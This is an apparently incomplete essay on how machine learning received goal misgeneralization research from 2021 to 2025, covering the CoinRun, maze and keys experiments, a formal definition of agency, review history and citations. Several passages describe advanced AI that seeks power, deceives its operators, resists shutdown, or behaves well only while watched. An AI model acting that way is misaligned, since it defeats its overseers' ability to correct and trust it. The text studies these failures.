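# How mainstream machine learning received goal misgeneralization research, 2021 to 2025

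## What did the goal misgeneralization papers show, and whom did they hope to convince?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. The standard example is a video-game character that learned to play on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When experimenters moved the coin, the character went to the far right as skillfully as before and left the coin behind.

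Two groups wrote the founding papers. The first was five researchers who had met through the AI Safety Camp, a research program. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), reported the coin experiment and three others, and called the failure an "objective robustness failure". A year later most of them, joined by David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, published a reworked version that renamed the failure, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. In October 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, extended the idea to other kinds of learning system in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

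### Skills, goals and unfamiliar situations

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network, so that the agent collects more reward. The designer writes the reward function and chooses the training environments, but does not write a goal into the policy. Any goal the agent ends up with is a by-product of what earned reward in the situations it met during training.

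Training never covers every situation a system will meet later. A difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets later is called a distribution shift, and doing well despite one is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, or OOD robustness. Most research on it concerns classifiers. Koch and colleagues give the stock example of a classifier that learned about cows from pictures of Alpine pastures and will typically fail to recognize a cow on a sandy beach. Failure in reinforcement learning is usually pictured in much the same way, as capability misgeneralization, in which an agent in an unfamiliar environment gets stuck, acts at random or dies.

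People who worried about such failures before 2021 often described them as accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the word for unintended harmful behavior that a badly designed AI system may produce, and sorted five research problems by their source. Harmful side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. Scalable supervision is needed when an objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. Unsafe exploration and distribution shift involve undesirable behavior during the learning process. This scheme separates wrong objectives from distribution shift. Goal misgeneralization falls between the two, because the designer's objective is right, but when the distribution shifts, the system behaves as if it had been given the wrong one.

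Koch and colleagues thought the distinction mattered because the two kinds of failure can do different amounts of harm. They argue that an incapable agent can at worst cause an accident through incompetence, such as when a self-driving car fails to brake. An agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its skills to reach states that its designer would consider arbitrarily bad. The contrast is not strict, since an incompetent controller in a chemical plant could also do enormous damage. But greater skill should make incompetence rarer, and it makes a wrong goal more harmful. Langosco and colleagues extend the argument to advanced AI, saying that a system that competently pursues a misaligned goal may seek power, deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down. In their slides for the conference, they describe the threat as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal".

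### The coin, the cheese and the keys

CoinRun, the coin game, began as a test of ordinary generalization. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it at OpenAI because researchers customarily trained and tested agents on the same levels, which hid how much the agents overfit. A program generates each level from a random seed. The character starts at the far left and earns reward only by reaching a single coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. Cobbe and colleagues drew training and test levels from the same distribution, and agents still overfit substantially when they had fewer than 4,000 levels to learn from. The game then became part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark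 Reinforcement Learning* that an agent must learn a policy that is "robust across all axes of variation" to master any of these games, but the coin's position was not one of those axes, because it was always at the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues exploited that omission by training agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps with the coin in its usual place, then testing them on new levels with the coin in a random but accessible spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so their skills had survived the shift. The result held across ten random seeds. For comparison, the conference slides include a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

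"The agent ignores the coin" slightly overstates the finding, because the coin apparently still had some influence on the agents' behavior. An agent that is indifferent to the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their trained agents missed it less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training.

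The team then randomized the coin's position in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels steeply reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. This shows that the network could learn to seek the coin, so the original failure did not come from a lack of capacity. It also makes the fix look like ordinary good practice, since a robustness researcher would have recommended more varied training data without mentioning goals. But somebody has to know which feature to vary. The original 100,000 levels were diverse in nearly every respect and still gave the agent no opportunity to learn that the goal was to reach the coin.

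A second game replaced the coin with a piece of cheese in a maze. In the original Procgen version, the cheese can be anywhere. The experimenters fixed it in the upper right corner during training and placed it at random during testing, and the agent still ran to the upper right corner. They then let the cheese appear at random within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged that region step by step. Performance on the fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The authors found this somewhat surprising. Going to the corner no longer always earned the reward in training, yet training on the correct reward had not eliminated the behavior. The new cheese positions were all still near the corner, which may be why they changed the agent's behavior less than a few widely scattered coins had.

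In both of these games, the agent had to choose between a visual feature (coin, cheese) and a position. To rule out position as a factor, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases in which the path to the gem ran through the red line). Nothing in training had established whether color or shape mattered, so Langosco and colleagues call the behavior goal misgeneralization only if the designer is assumed to have wanted lines and not gems. The trial measures an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning process to prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well.

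In the keys-and-chests game, the wrong goal began as a means to the reward. The agent walks through a maze, collecting keys and spending one on each chest it opens, and only opening chests brings reward. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that hunted for them did well. Test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, as if collecting keys were an end in itself, although half of them were now useless and the detour lowered its time-discounted return. Occasionally it also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. That looks more like confusion than competence, which makes this a less clear example of goal misgeneralization than the coin.

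In the last experiment, Langosco and colleagues returned to CoinRun to find out which part of the agent was at fault. The agents had learned by an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current state, and the actor chooses actions and learns from those estimates. If the critic had learned to value the coin, the fault would lie with the actor alone. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no significant difference to the estimates, but being near the end of the level made a large one.

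The critic wrongly gave the highest value to the wall at the end of the level, but the actor had learned a different objective. The experimenters showed this by making the wall permeable and watching what the agent did. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead the agent kept moving right, through the wall, every time (n=114). The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", while the designer had wanted "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Repairing the critic might not be enough, since an actor can diverge even from a critic that has learned the true values. The result also makes it hard to say that this agent has a single goal.

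From these cases, Langosco and colleagues draw two necessary conditions for the failure. First, training has to be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a shift, since otherwise it only memorizes sequences of actions. Second, there has to be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same terms, describing a proxy goal as one that encourages similar behavior to the intended goal in the training environment but not in new ones. Neither condition guarantees a failure. Whether the agent learns the proxy depends on its inductive biases, and Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to win when they are simpler to learn than the intended goal or bring more frequent feedback. They draw a comparison with humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive fitness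 but who mostly care about things like food and love. They left the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn for future work. In May 2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes as its starting point the lack of a predictive understanding of how such behavior arises.

Koch and colleagues acknowledged that although their experiments in toy games demonstrate that these failures exist, they do not prove that the failures will occur in problems of interest.

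### When does a policy have a goal?

An obvious objection is that a CoinRun agent has no goals. It is a network that maps pixels to button presses, and "it wants to reach the end of the level" may be a manner of speaking. In 2021 Koch and colleagues answered informally with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps predict what it does. For the conference version, Krueger proposed a more exact answer, taken from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

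Orseau and colleagues start from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of Go" is short and predicts a great deal. Whether to call something an agent thus depends on whether a mechanical or a goal-based description better explains its behavior.

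Probability theory makes the comparison precise. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did. Consider every candidate goal, work out how likely τ would be if the system were pursuing that goal, and average the results, weighting each goal by its prior plausibility. This gives p_agt(τ). Do the same with fixed rules that map observations to actions, which Orseau and colleagues call devices, and the result is p_dev(τ). If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

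$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the trajectories it produces there, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). The second condition means that pursuit of some goal explains the policy's behavior better than a fixed set of reactions does.

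They tested the definition in a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which a marker moves up, down, left or right toward a goal square. The table gives the logarithms of the two probabilities (closer to zero means more likely) and the resulting probability that the system is an agent.

| Behavior | log p_agt | log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place, as in training | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
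| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random away from a memorized path (capability misgeneralization) | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is (robust agent) | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classes the wanderer as a device and the other three as agents. The misgeneralizing agent and the robust one have the same score in the last column, so only the misgeneralizing agent's low reward distinguishes them. The experimenters generated the trajectories from rules written to imitate each kind of behavior, so the test confirms that the definition sorts clear cases as expected but does not show how it would treat a trained network.

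Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a formal test for whether a system has a goal would be hard to apply to a trained agent, because a useful prior over all possible goals is difficult to write down and the computation becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun they therefore relied on observing the agent and on probes such as the permeable wall. A skeptic could object that "move right" is nearly as short when written as a rule as when written as a goal, and that an agent that keeps moving right after passing through the end of the level is somewhat like a thermostat. But getting to the right in CoinRun takes well-timed jumps over obstacles that differ from level to level, which a short table of reactions could not produce. How convincing a reader finds the coin experiment depends a good deal on whether it seems more natural to say the agent follows a rule or pursues a goal.

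### Five more cases from DeepMind

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* broadened the definition to cover any robustness failure of a learning algorithm in which the learned program competently pursues an undesired goal. The definition no longer requires reinforcement learning or a calculation over agents and devices. Shah, Varma and colleagues also narrowed it by requiring that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. This excludes systems that purposefully pursue the wrong goal because they are incapable of achieving the right one, which the ICML definition includes. Applying the condition requires a judgment about what a model could have done, which an observer cannot read directly from its behavior.

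Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) offered five examples. The first in their summary for general readers, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, is an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert agent visits them in that order, and following it earns reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the reward it was getting. DeepMind had built this environment to study cultural transmission, and no one had designed it to produce this failure.

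In another example, the researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x+y−3. Each expression had two unknown variables, whose values the model had to ask for. Gopher then correctly evaluated expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one unnecessary question before answering, such as "What's 6?". In the prompt's examples, questions had always come before the answer. This resembles the surplus keys example, except that Gopher had learned the task from a prompt, without reward.

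In one gridworld, monsters threaten the agent, and during the short training episodes it needs shields more than anything else. Over longer periods it should switch to collecting apples, but it keeps collecting shields. In another, the agent never stops learning. It learns to chop trees as fast as possible and drives them extinct, when the best policy would have been to chop sustainably. The trees eventually grow back and the agent recovers, but with a slight change to the rules, so that extinct trees stayed extinct, it never could. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper, argues that continual training doesn't prevent the problem, because each new action is in effect a test of what the agent has learned so far.

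The fifth example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that would still explain in detail how best to rob a grocery store. It is the only one of the five examples that involves a model trained for general public use. It is also the least certain, because the people who rated the model's answers in training were told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded this kind of reply.

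The strength of the five examples as evidence depends partly on how the researchers found them, which the same post recounts from memory. The cultural transmission and InstructGPT examples arose without any coaxing, and the arithmetic prompt worked at once. The monster gridworld needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agent could escape the monsters without shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other ideas failed altogether. The team had guessed that a model used to summarizing news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a goal. The examples therefore show that the failure can arise in several kinds of system, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. The researchers did not claim more than this, and they invited follow-up work on how likely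 the failure is in practice.

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues are concerned about systems far more advanced than gridworld agents. They ask readers to imagine two such systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has an undesired goal and is clever enough to know that its designers will penalize it if they see it acting on that goal. Both behave identically during training, so a correct reward cannot guarantee that training produces the first rather than the second. This is a thought experiment, and none of the five examples involves deception, but the examples support its premise that correct feedback can be consistent with more than one goal.

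### The people they had in mind

When the five original authors released their experiments in 2021, they told fellow alignment researchers that they hoped the work would "help convince researchers in the broader ML community" that the problem was real, and they singled out those who study OOD robustness. They added that the problem might already seem obvious to many people in alignment. Langosco and colleagues note that concerns of this sort had been circulating outside academic publishing since at least 2016. The existing arguments were detailed but lacked an example of a trained agent that visibly misgeneralized its goal.

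Koch, Langosco and their co-authors hoped the CoinRun agent might become a handy way to explain how goals can go wrong under a correct reward. A clip of a boat-racing program had already done this for reward misspecification, in which the reward itself fails to capture what the designer wanted. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, described the program, which had learned to play CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress toward the finish. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

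The parallel is imperfect because the boat earns a high score in the game it trained on, so anybody watching can tell that something other than poor learning has happened. The CoinRun agent earns a low score, and only after its environment changes. Researchers who study models that do well in training and badly afterwards already have a category for that, and the papers gave them reason to use it. The abstract of the ICML paper describes goal misgeneralization as "a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure", and the text relates it to spurious correlations and shortcuts, which are features and rules that serve a model well in training and mislead it elsewhere. Describing the problem in these terms was the natural way to address robustness researchers, but it also gave them grounds to conclude that they already knew it. Koch and colleagues partly expected this. They wrote that practitioners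 of deep reinforcement learning might well be aware that such failures were possible, but that discussion of them as a distinct class was missing.

Whether mainstream machine learning was convinced depends on what counts as mainstream. Work can be mainstream by venue, if it appears in the main track of a large general conference, where reviewers come from the whole field, rather than in a safety workshop or online forum. It can also be mainstream by authorship, if it is written by people with no earlier publications on alignment. Work often meets only one of these criteria. ICML listed the paper by Langosco and colleagues as a poster in 2022, with keywords that include robustness, deep reinforcement learning and safety, so it was mainstream by venue. It was not mainstream by authorship, since it grew out of the AI Safety Camp and had funding from Open Philanthropy, a large supporter of work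 on AI risk. Its acceptance is evidence of what reviewers considered publishable, but whether the idea spread depends on what other people did with it afterwards.

One hypothesis is that the work led researchers who had thought of safety as preventing accidents, or who had worked on robustness with no interest in safety, to start asking what goal a system has learned, how to find out, and what a capable system with the wrong goal might do. If so, their papers would measure goal failures separately from capability failures and cite misalignment (a system's competent pursuit of goals its designers did not intend) as a reason for the research.

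Under the rival hypothesis, absorption, researchers would cite the coin experiment as one more instance of poor generalization, alongside the cow on the beach, and treat it with the remedies they already had, such as more diverse data or better regularization. They would lose the distinction between an agent that loses a skill and one that keeps it but uses it for the wrong purpose, because a single test score covers both. The research could still be useful to people who worry about misalignment, since a method that gets the agent to the coin works whatever its inventor thinks about goals. Some ideas could also pass in both directions between work on distribution shift and work on AI safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (May 2025) still treats these as the subjects of two research communities, and pairs particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems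 to bring them closer together.

A citation alone is consistent with either hypothesis, and so is reuse of the modified CoinRun levels. A paper by researchers new to alignment is more informative if it reports where the agent went when it missed the coin and explains why that is worth knowing.

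## How were the papers presented and reviewed?

Of the two founding papers, only the one by Langosco, Koch and their co-authors is known to have passed review at a main conference. The group started the work at the AI Safety Camp, presented it at a workshop for robustness specialists and then at ICML, and rewrote the paper along the way. DeepMind's paper has remained a preprint, as far as public records show. ICML kept its reviews private, so the best evidence of how the group adapted the idea for a mainstream audience is the paper's successive versions.

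### From a safety camp to a robustness workshop

Koch and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 28 May 2021 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before or without peer review. The project drew on alignment research. Evan Hubinger advised the group throughout, and they named his 2019 paper on "risks from learned optimization" as an important inspiration. Two of the four experiments were based on proposals from the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish informally. Hubinger had suggested the cheese maze there in 2020, in a post about studying "inner alignment" empirically. Matthew Barnett had suggested the keys and chests in 2019 as a way to show "mesa misalignment". Both terms concern a mismatch between the objective designers train a system on and the one it learns.

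The group's other adviser was Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's paper. The two founding papers were therefore not independent discoveries, and DeepMind's interest does not show that the idea had spread beyond people who already cared about it.

In July 2021 the group presented the work at *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, a one-day ICML workshop. The organizers, including Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, wanted algorithms that detect when the data have changed, better estimates of a model's confidence, and models that learn underlying causes. Their examples were self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, and a digit classifier that confidently labels a picture of a cat as a digit. These goals reflect the accident framing, in which safety means preventing unintended harm from unreliable systems.

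The paper was one of more than a hundred posters, most of them about measuring uncertainty or detecting unfamiliar inputs. Only five had reinforcement learning in their titles. The paper still fit in, because another poster was an empirical study of invariant risk minimization, a method for learning features that stay predictive across environments, which Koch and colleagues had named as a possible remedy for the problem they described. Within two months of the preprint, the group had presented the work to the researchers they most wanted to convince. How those researchers responded is unknown because poster conversations are not recorded.

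### The rewriting

Krueger became involved after the first preprint. He had already worked in both fields. Koch and colleagues had cited his method for OOD generalization, risk extrapolation, and he had co-authored a 2018 paper on aligning agents through reward modeling. According to the ICML paper's statement of contributions, he proposed the formal definition and the experiment that enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and made "major contributions to the writing and presentation". The table compares the main stages of the text.

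| | Preprint and workshop, 2021 | ICML paper, 2022 | Final preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the failure | Objective robustness failure | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Described as a type of | OOD robustness failure | OOD robustness failure | OOD generalization failure |
| Meaning of "goal" | Informal, from Dennett's intentional stance | Formal, from agents and devices | Formal, from agents and devices |
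| Danger from advanced AI | A sentence on avoiding shutdown and a closing impact statement | A paragraph in the introduction | A paragraph in the introduction |
| New author | | Krueger | Laurent Orseau |

The abstract became more neutral after the workshop. Lauro Langosco and Lee Sharkey, the two authors named on the workshop's page, had written in the workshop abstract that the failure "presents different risks than the robustness problems usually considered in the literature", because the agent uses its capabilities to pursue the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues later replaced that sentence with an example of an agent that competently avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place, and noted that earlier work had concentrated on agents that fail to do anything sensible.

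The body of the ICML paper says more about danger than the body of the 2021 preprint. The preprint left most of this to a broader impact statement at the end, where the group wrote that highly capable agents with misaligned objectives could be catastrophic in the real world. They also considered misuse there, since someone who understands these failures might deliberately create a distribution shift that separates an agent's objective from the intended one. The ICML paper discusses power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown in its introduction, as a concern for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The abstract describes a type of robustness failure, and a reader had to continue into the first two pages to learn that the authors thought it could end with humans losing control.

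The slides for the conference talk are closer to the abstract. Langosco and colleagues used them to distinguish two ways of failing out of distribution, show the examples and outline the formal definition. Apart from the closing line about a threat model, the slides do not mention risks from advanced AI, though the speaker may have said more.

Inner alignment became less prominent. In the 2021 text, OOD robustness was the second-to-last topic in the survey of related work. In the ICML version it came first, followed by generalization in reinforcement learning, while mesa-optimization, the main subject of Hubinger's 2019 paper, came fourth. Mesa-optimization occurs when a model learns to run its own optimization process, such as a search over possible plans, without being explicitly trained to. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, that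 mesa-optimization could cause harm without distribution shift, and that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

That matched the evidence, because nothing in the coin experiment shows a network searching over plans. It also let robustness researchers accept the whole paper without first accepting a speculative account of what happens inside neural networks.

Langosco and colleagues also tied their work to robustness research by relating their results to underspecification, a problem that a large group of researchers had described in 2020. Many rules can fit the training data equally well, so developers may have to supply more information to single out the one they want. Langosco and colleagues concluded that in the coin and cheese levels, goal misgeneralization is unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behavior. They also claimed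 some novelty, saying that earlier work on out-of-distribution robustness had largely failed to separate goal failures from capability failures.

The old name came from a 2020 post by Hubinger on inner alignment terminology, and the authors seem to have replaced it in a hurry. According to one sentence in the ICML paper, learning invariant predictors might "increase goal misgeneralization", the opposite of what the authors must have meant. The sentence would make sense if it had originally read "increase objective robustness". The legend of the coin results graph still describes a policy as "fully objective nonrobust".

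After the conference the authors revised the text again. In the final preprint they changed "robustness" to "generalization" in the definition and in much of the surrounding discussion. They also softened their ICML claim that their experiments demonstrate that the failure "can be a significant issue, even when capability generalization failures are rare", writing only that the experiments "showcase" it. They kept the paragraph about AGI. These revisions came after acceptance, so no reviewer could have made them a condition of publication. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting reviewers with the earlier revisions.

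### What reviewers may have asked for

ICML's *Review Form* for 2022 told reviewers that they were writing for the paper's authors and a meta-reviewer, who wanted their opinion of the paper's relevance, soundness, novelty, completeness and presentation. By its own account, ICML first published reviews of accepted papers in 2025, so the reviews of the 2022 goal misgeneralization paper and the authors' replies are not public.

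In its first review phase, ICML assigned two reviewers to each submission and rejected it if both reviews were negative and the area chair, the senior researcher in charge of the paper, agreed with them. This paper passed that phase, so either at least one of its first two reviews was not negative or the area chair disagreed with both.

Of all the changes, the formal definition looks most like an answer to a reviewer. In 2021, Koch and colleagues said that a formal definition of an agent's objective was outside the scope of their project. A reviewer could reasonably have asked what it means for a network to have a goal. But Koch and colleagues didn't need a reviewer to point out this gap, because they had called a more rigorous understanding "obviously desirable" in the same preprint. Krueger, who proposed the definition, is listed as an author on the ICML paper, so he had joined before the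 author list closed.

Orseau ran the gridworld test of the definition, which came later. Langosco and colleagues explain in their acknowledgements that he joined after the deadline for adding authors, so his name is on the final preprint but not the conference paper. ICML's deadlines were 20 January 2022 for abstracts and 27 January for full papers. It is therefore likely that the reviewers first saw a paper without this test and that the authors added it during or after review. The abstract in the official proceedings also suggests this, because it lacks the paper's sentence about formalizing the distinction, though authors often forget to update such records. They may also have decided to test their definition without being asked.

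The reframing around robustness is even harder to attribute to reviewers. The group had chosen a robustness workshop and described the failure as one of robustness before anyone at ICML reviewed the full paper. They had then added a co-author who worked on OOD generalization. Either fact could explain the new order of topics without pressure from the conference.

ICML had no obvious category for the subject. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", by Langosco and colleagues, is listed in the program under eight keywords, three of which are versions of "Everything Else" (for deep learning, reinforcement learning and a group of topics abbreviated SA, for social aspects). None of the eight includes alignment, and safety shares a keyword with fairness, equity and justice. The most specific of the others are robustness, deep reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning,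 which means inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning fits because researchers in that area have long known that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. If the program chairs matched papers with reviewers by keyword, as is common, this paper probably went to people who worked on reinforcement learning or robustness.

The paper also had a spotlight talk, the normal format for accepted papers that year. According to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview*, the conference accepted 1,233 of 5,630 submissions, or about 22%. Of those, 1,115 received spotlights and 118 received longer oral presentations. Acceptance was selective, but the spotlight does not indicate that the reviewers thought this paper better than most of those they accepted.

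### DeepMind's preprint and a workshop follow-up

Unlike the abstract by Langosco and colleagues, the abstract of DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* begins with the field of AI alignment and its concern with systems that pursue unintended goals. It then describes goal misgeneralization as "a specific form of robustness failure" before discussing catastrophic risk, which Langosco and colleagues had left out of their abstract.

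The DeepMind team posted the paper on 4 October 2022 and revised it on 2 November. The revised version is labeled "Preprint. Under review." and names no conference. No public record shows that a main conference accepted it, and no reviews are known to be public. This is too little evidence to conclude that mainstream reviewers welcomed the version of the idea that led with robustness and rejected the one that led with alignment. The team may have withdrawn the paper or lost interest in publishing it formally. Reviewers might also have had objections unrelated to alignment, because the paper was a collection of examples, one of which came from an existing environment.

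Shah and colleagues reached readers without depending on a conference. On 7 October they presented the work to the general public on DeepMind's website, and they wrote *More examples of goal misgeneralization* for alignment researchers. The discussion of that post is the closest thing to a public review of the paper. In it, they answered questions and described their failed attempts, which a conference reviewer would probably also have asked about.

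A close follow-up, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, was presented in 2023 at a workshop on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning at NeurIPS, another of the field's largest conferences. Krueger was also part of the original group. They studied a simple environment in which the experimenters could specify some goals to the agent explicitly and not others. Agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice among them was often inexplicable. This complicates the picture of an agent that has swapped one goal for another. The researchers also explored whether subtle features of the environment were acting as unintended instructions, and remarked that few others had yet studied the problem.

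### An argument about existential risk at ICLR

A third paper, mainly about concerns over advanced AI, presented the idea at a main conference. Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, posted the first version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) on 30 August 2022, five weeks before DeepMind's paper appeared. It began as a first-person report meant to introduce the alignment problem to people who already knew machine learning. Ngo described a hypothetical training process in three phases and placed goal misgeneralization in the last, after a system has learned to plan and to understand how its developers train it.

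Early readers disagreed about whether the translation worked. One, trying to anticipate skeptical machine learning researchers, found the claims about large-scale goals less convincing than the rest. That reader also objected that only a footnote explained why some AGIs should not be relied on to supervise others, which was that they might collude. Another asked whether the problems in the second phase would arise at all if the rewards in the first had been specified correctly, since a system that had learned perfect proxies might have no reason to deceive anyone. Ngo replied that a system was very unlikely to have perfect proxies by the time it understood its own situation, because the world is so large that it would still have much to learn. A third reader preferred Ngo's earlier, more philosophical introduction, but thought the new one did reasonably well at addressing machine learning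 researchers in their own terms. Ngo thought the new one was better because its concepts were closer to things that researchers could investigate directly.

The paper went through five versions in a year before the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published it in 2024, with Lawrence Chan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sören Mindermann of the University of Oxford and the Mila institute as co-authors. Three more versions followed, the last in May 2025. In the abstract of the fifth version, from September 2023, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann end by saying they will outline how misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world" and review research that could prevent this. They left that sentence out of the abstract published at ICLR (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), where they describe a "position paper" about the technical difficulty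 of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems" and end by warning that such systems may appear aligned when they are not. Like Langosco and colleagues two years earlier, they gave the conference a milder abstract than their earlier one. The change is one of emphasis, since the published abstract still describes systems that act deceptively and seek power.

When ICLR accepted the paper, Ngo said that, to his knowledge, no major machine learning conference had previously accepted a high-level case for misalignment as an existential risk, though the goal misgeneralization paper had made such a case "a little bit" at ICML. That qualification seems about right, because the ICML reviewers were judging a set of experiments accompanied by a paragraph about losing control of AI, and they could have recommended acceptance while thinking the paragraph far-fetched. The ICLR paper's contribution was the case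 for misalignment, so its reviewers had to consider that case worth publishing, whether or not they agreed with it. By then ChatGPT had been public for more than a year and the risks of advanced AI had become a much more common topic, which may have done as much to make such a paper acceptable as any goal misgeneralization experiment.

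## Who cites the papers, and for what?

A search found no dated citation counts reliable enough to compare the two founding papers with a general work on generalization in reinforcement learning, such as the paper that introduced Procgen. Langosco and colleagues posted seven versions of the first founding paper between May 2021 and January 2023, and the title and lead author changed along the way. Other researchers cite it as Koch et al. 2021, di Langosco et al. 2022 or Langosco et al. 2023, and some cite the preprint and the conference paper as separate works, so a database could easily count one citing paper twice. The comparison with Procgen would also be unfair, because people who run experiments on its games normally cite the Procgen paper whatever they think about generalization.

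It is easier to find out what people cite the papers for. A citing passage can do one of four things:

- give the coin experiment or a similar result as a passing example of failure under distribution shift
- reuse the environments, an experiment or a method
- adopt the distinction between an agent that loses its skills and one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal
- use the results as a premise in an argument that AI systems may be misaligned

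Most papers from outside safety research would cite the work only as a passing example if mainstream researchers had simply absorbed it, but more would adopt the distinction if the work had changed how those researchers think about failure.

Eight full-text searches of arXiv and a few leads from other sources found 16 citing papers from 2022 to 2026. The table groups them by field and by the main purpose of the citation.

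| Field | Passing example | Reuse | Distinction | Premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Causal reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety and governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language-model experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

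These numbers show that each kind of citation exists, but not how common it is. The sample is small, and full-text search favors papers that use the term "goal misgeneralization". The search will miss many papers that cite the coin experiment in a list of spurious correlations, so the sample probably overstates the share that adopt the distinction. This bias may also explain why the row for robustness, the field that the original group most wanted to reach, is empty. Citations are also weak evidence of influence, because researchers sometimes add a reference at a reviewer's request and can learn from a talk that they never cite.

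### Misalignment as another word for shortcuts

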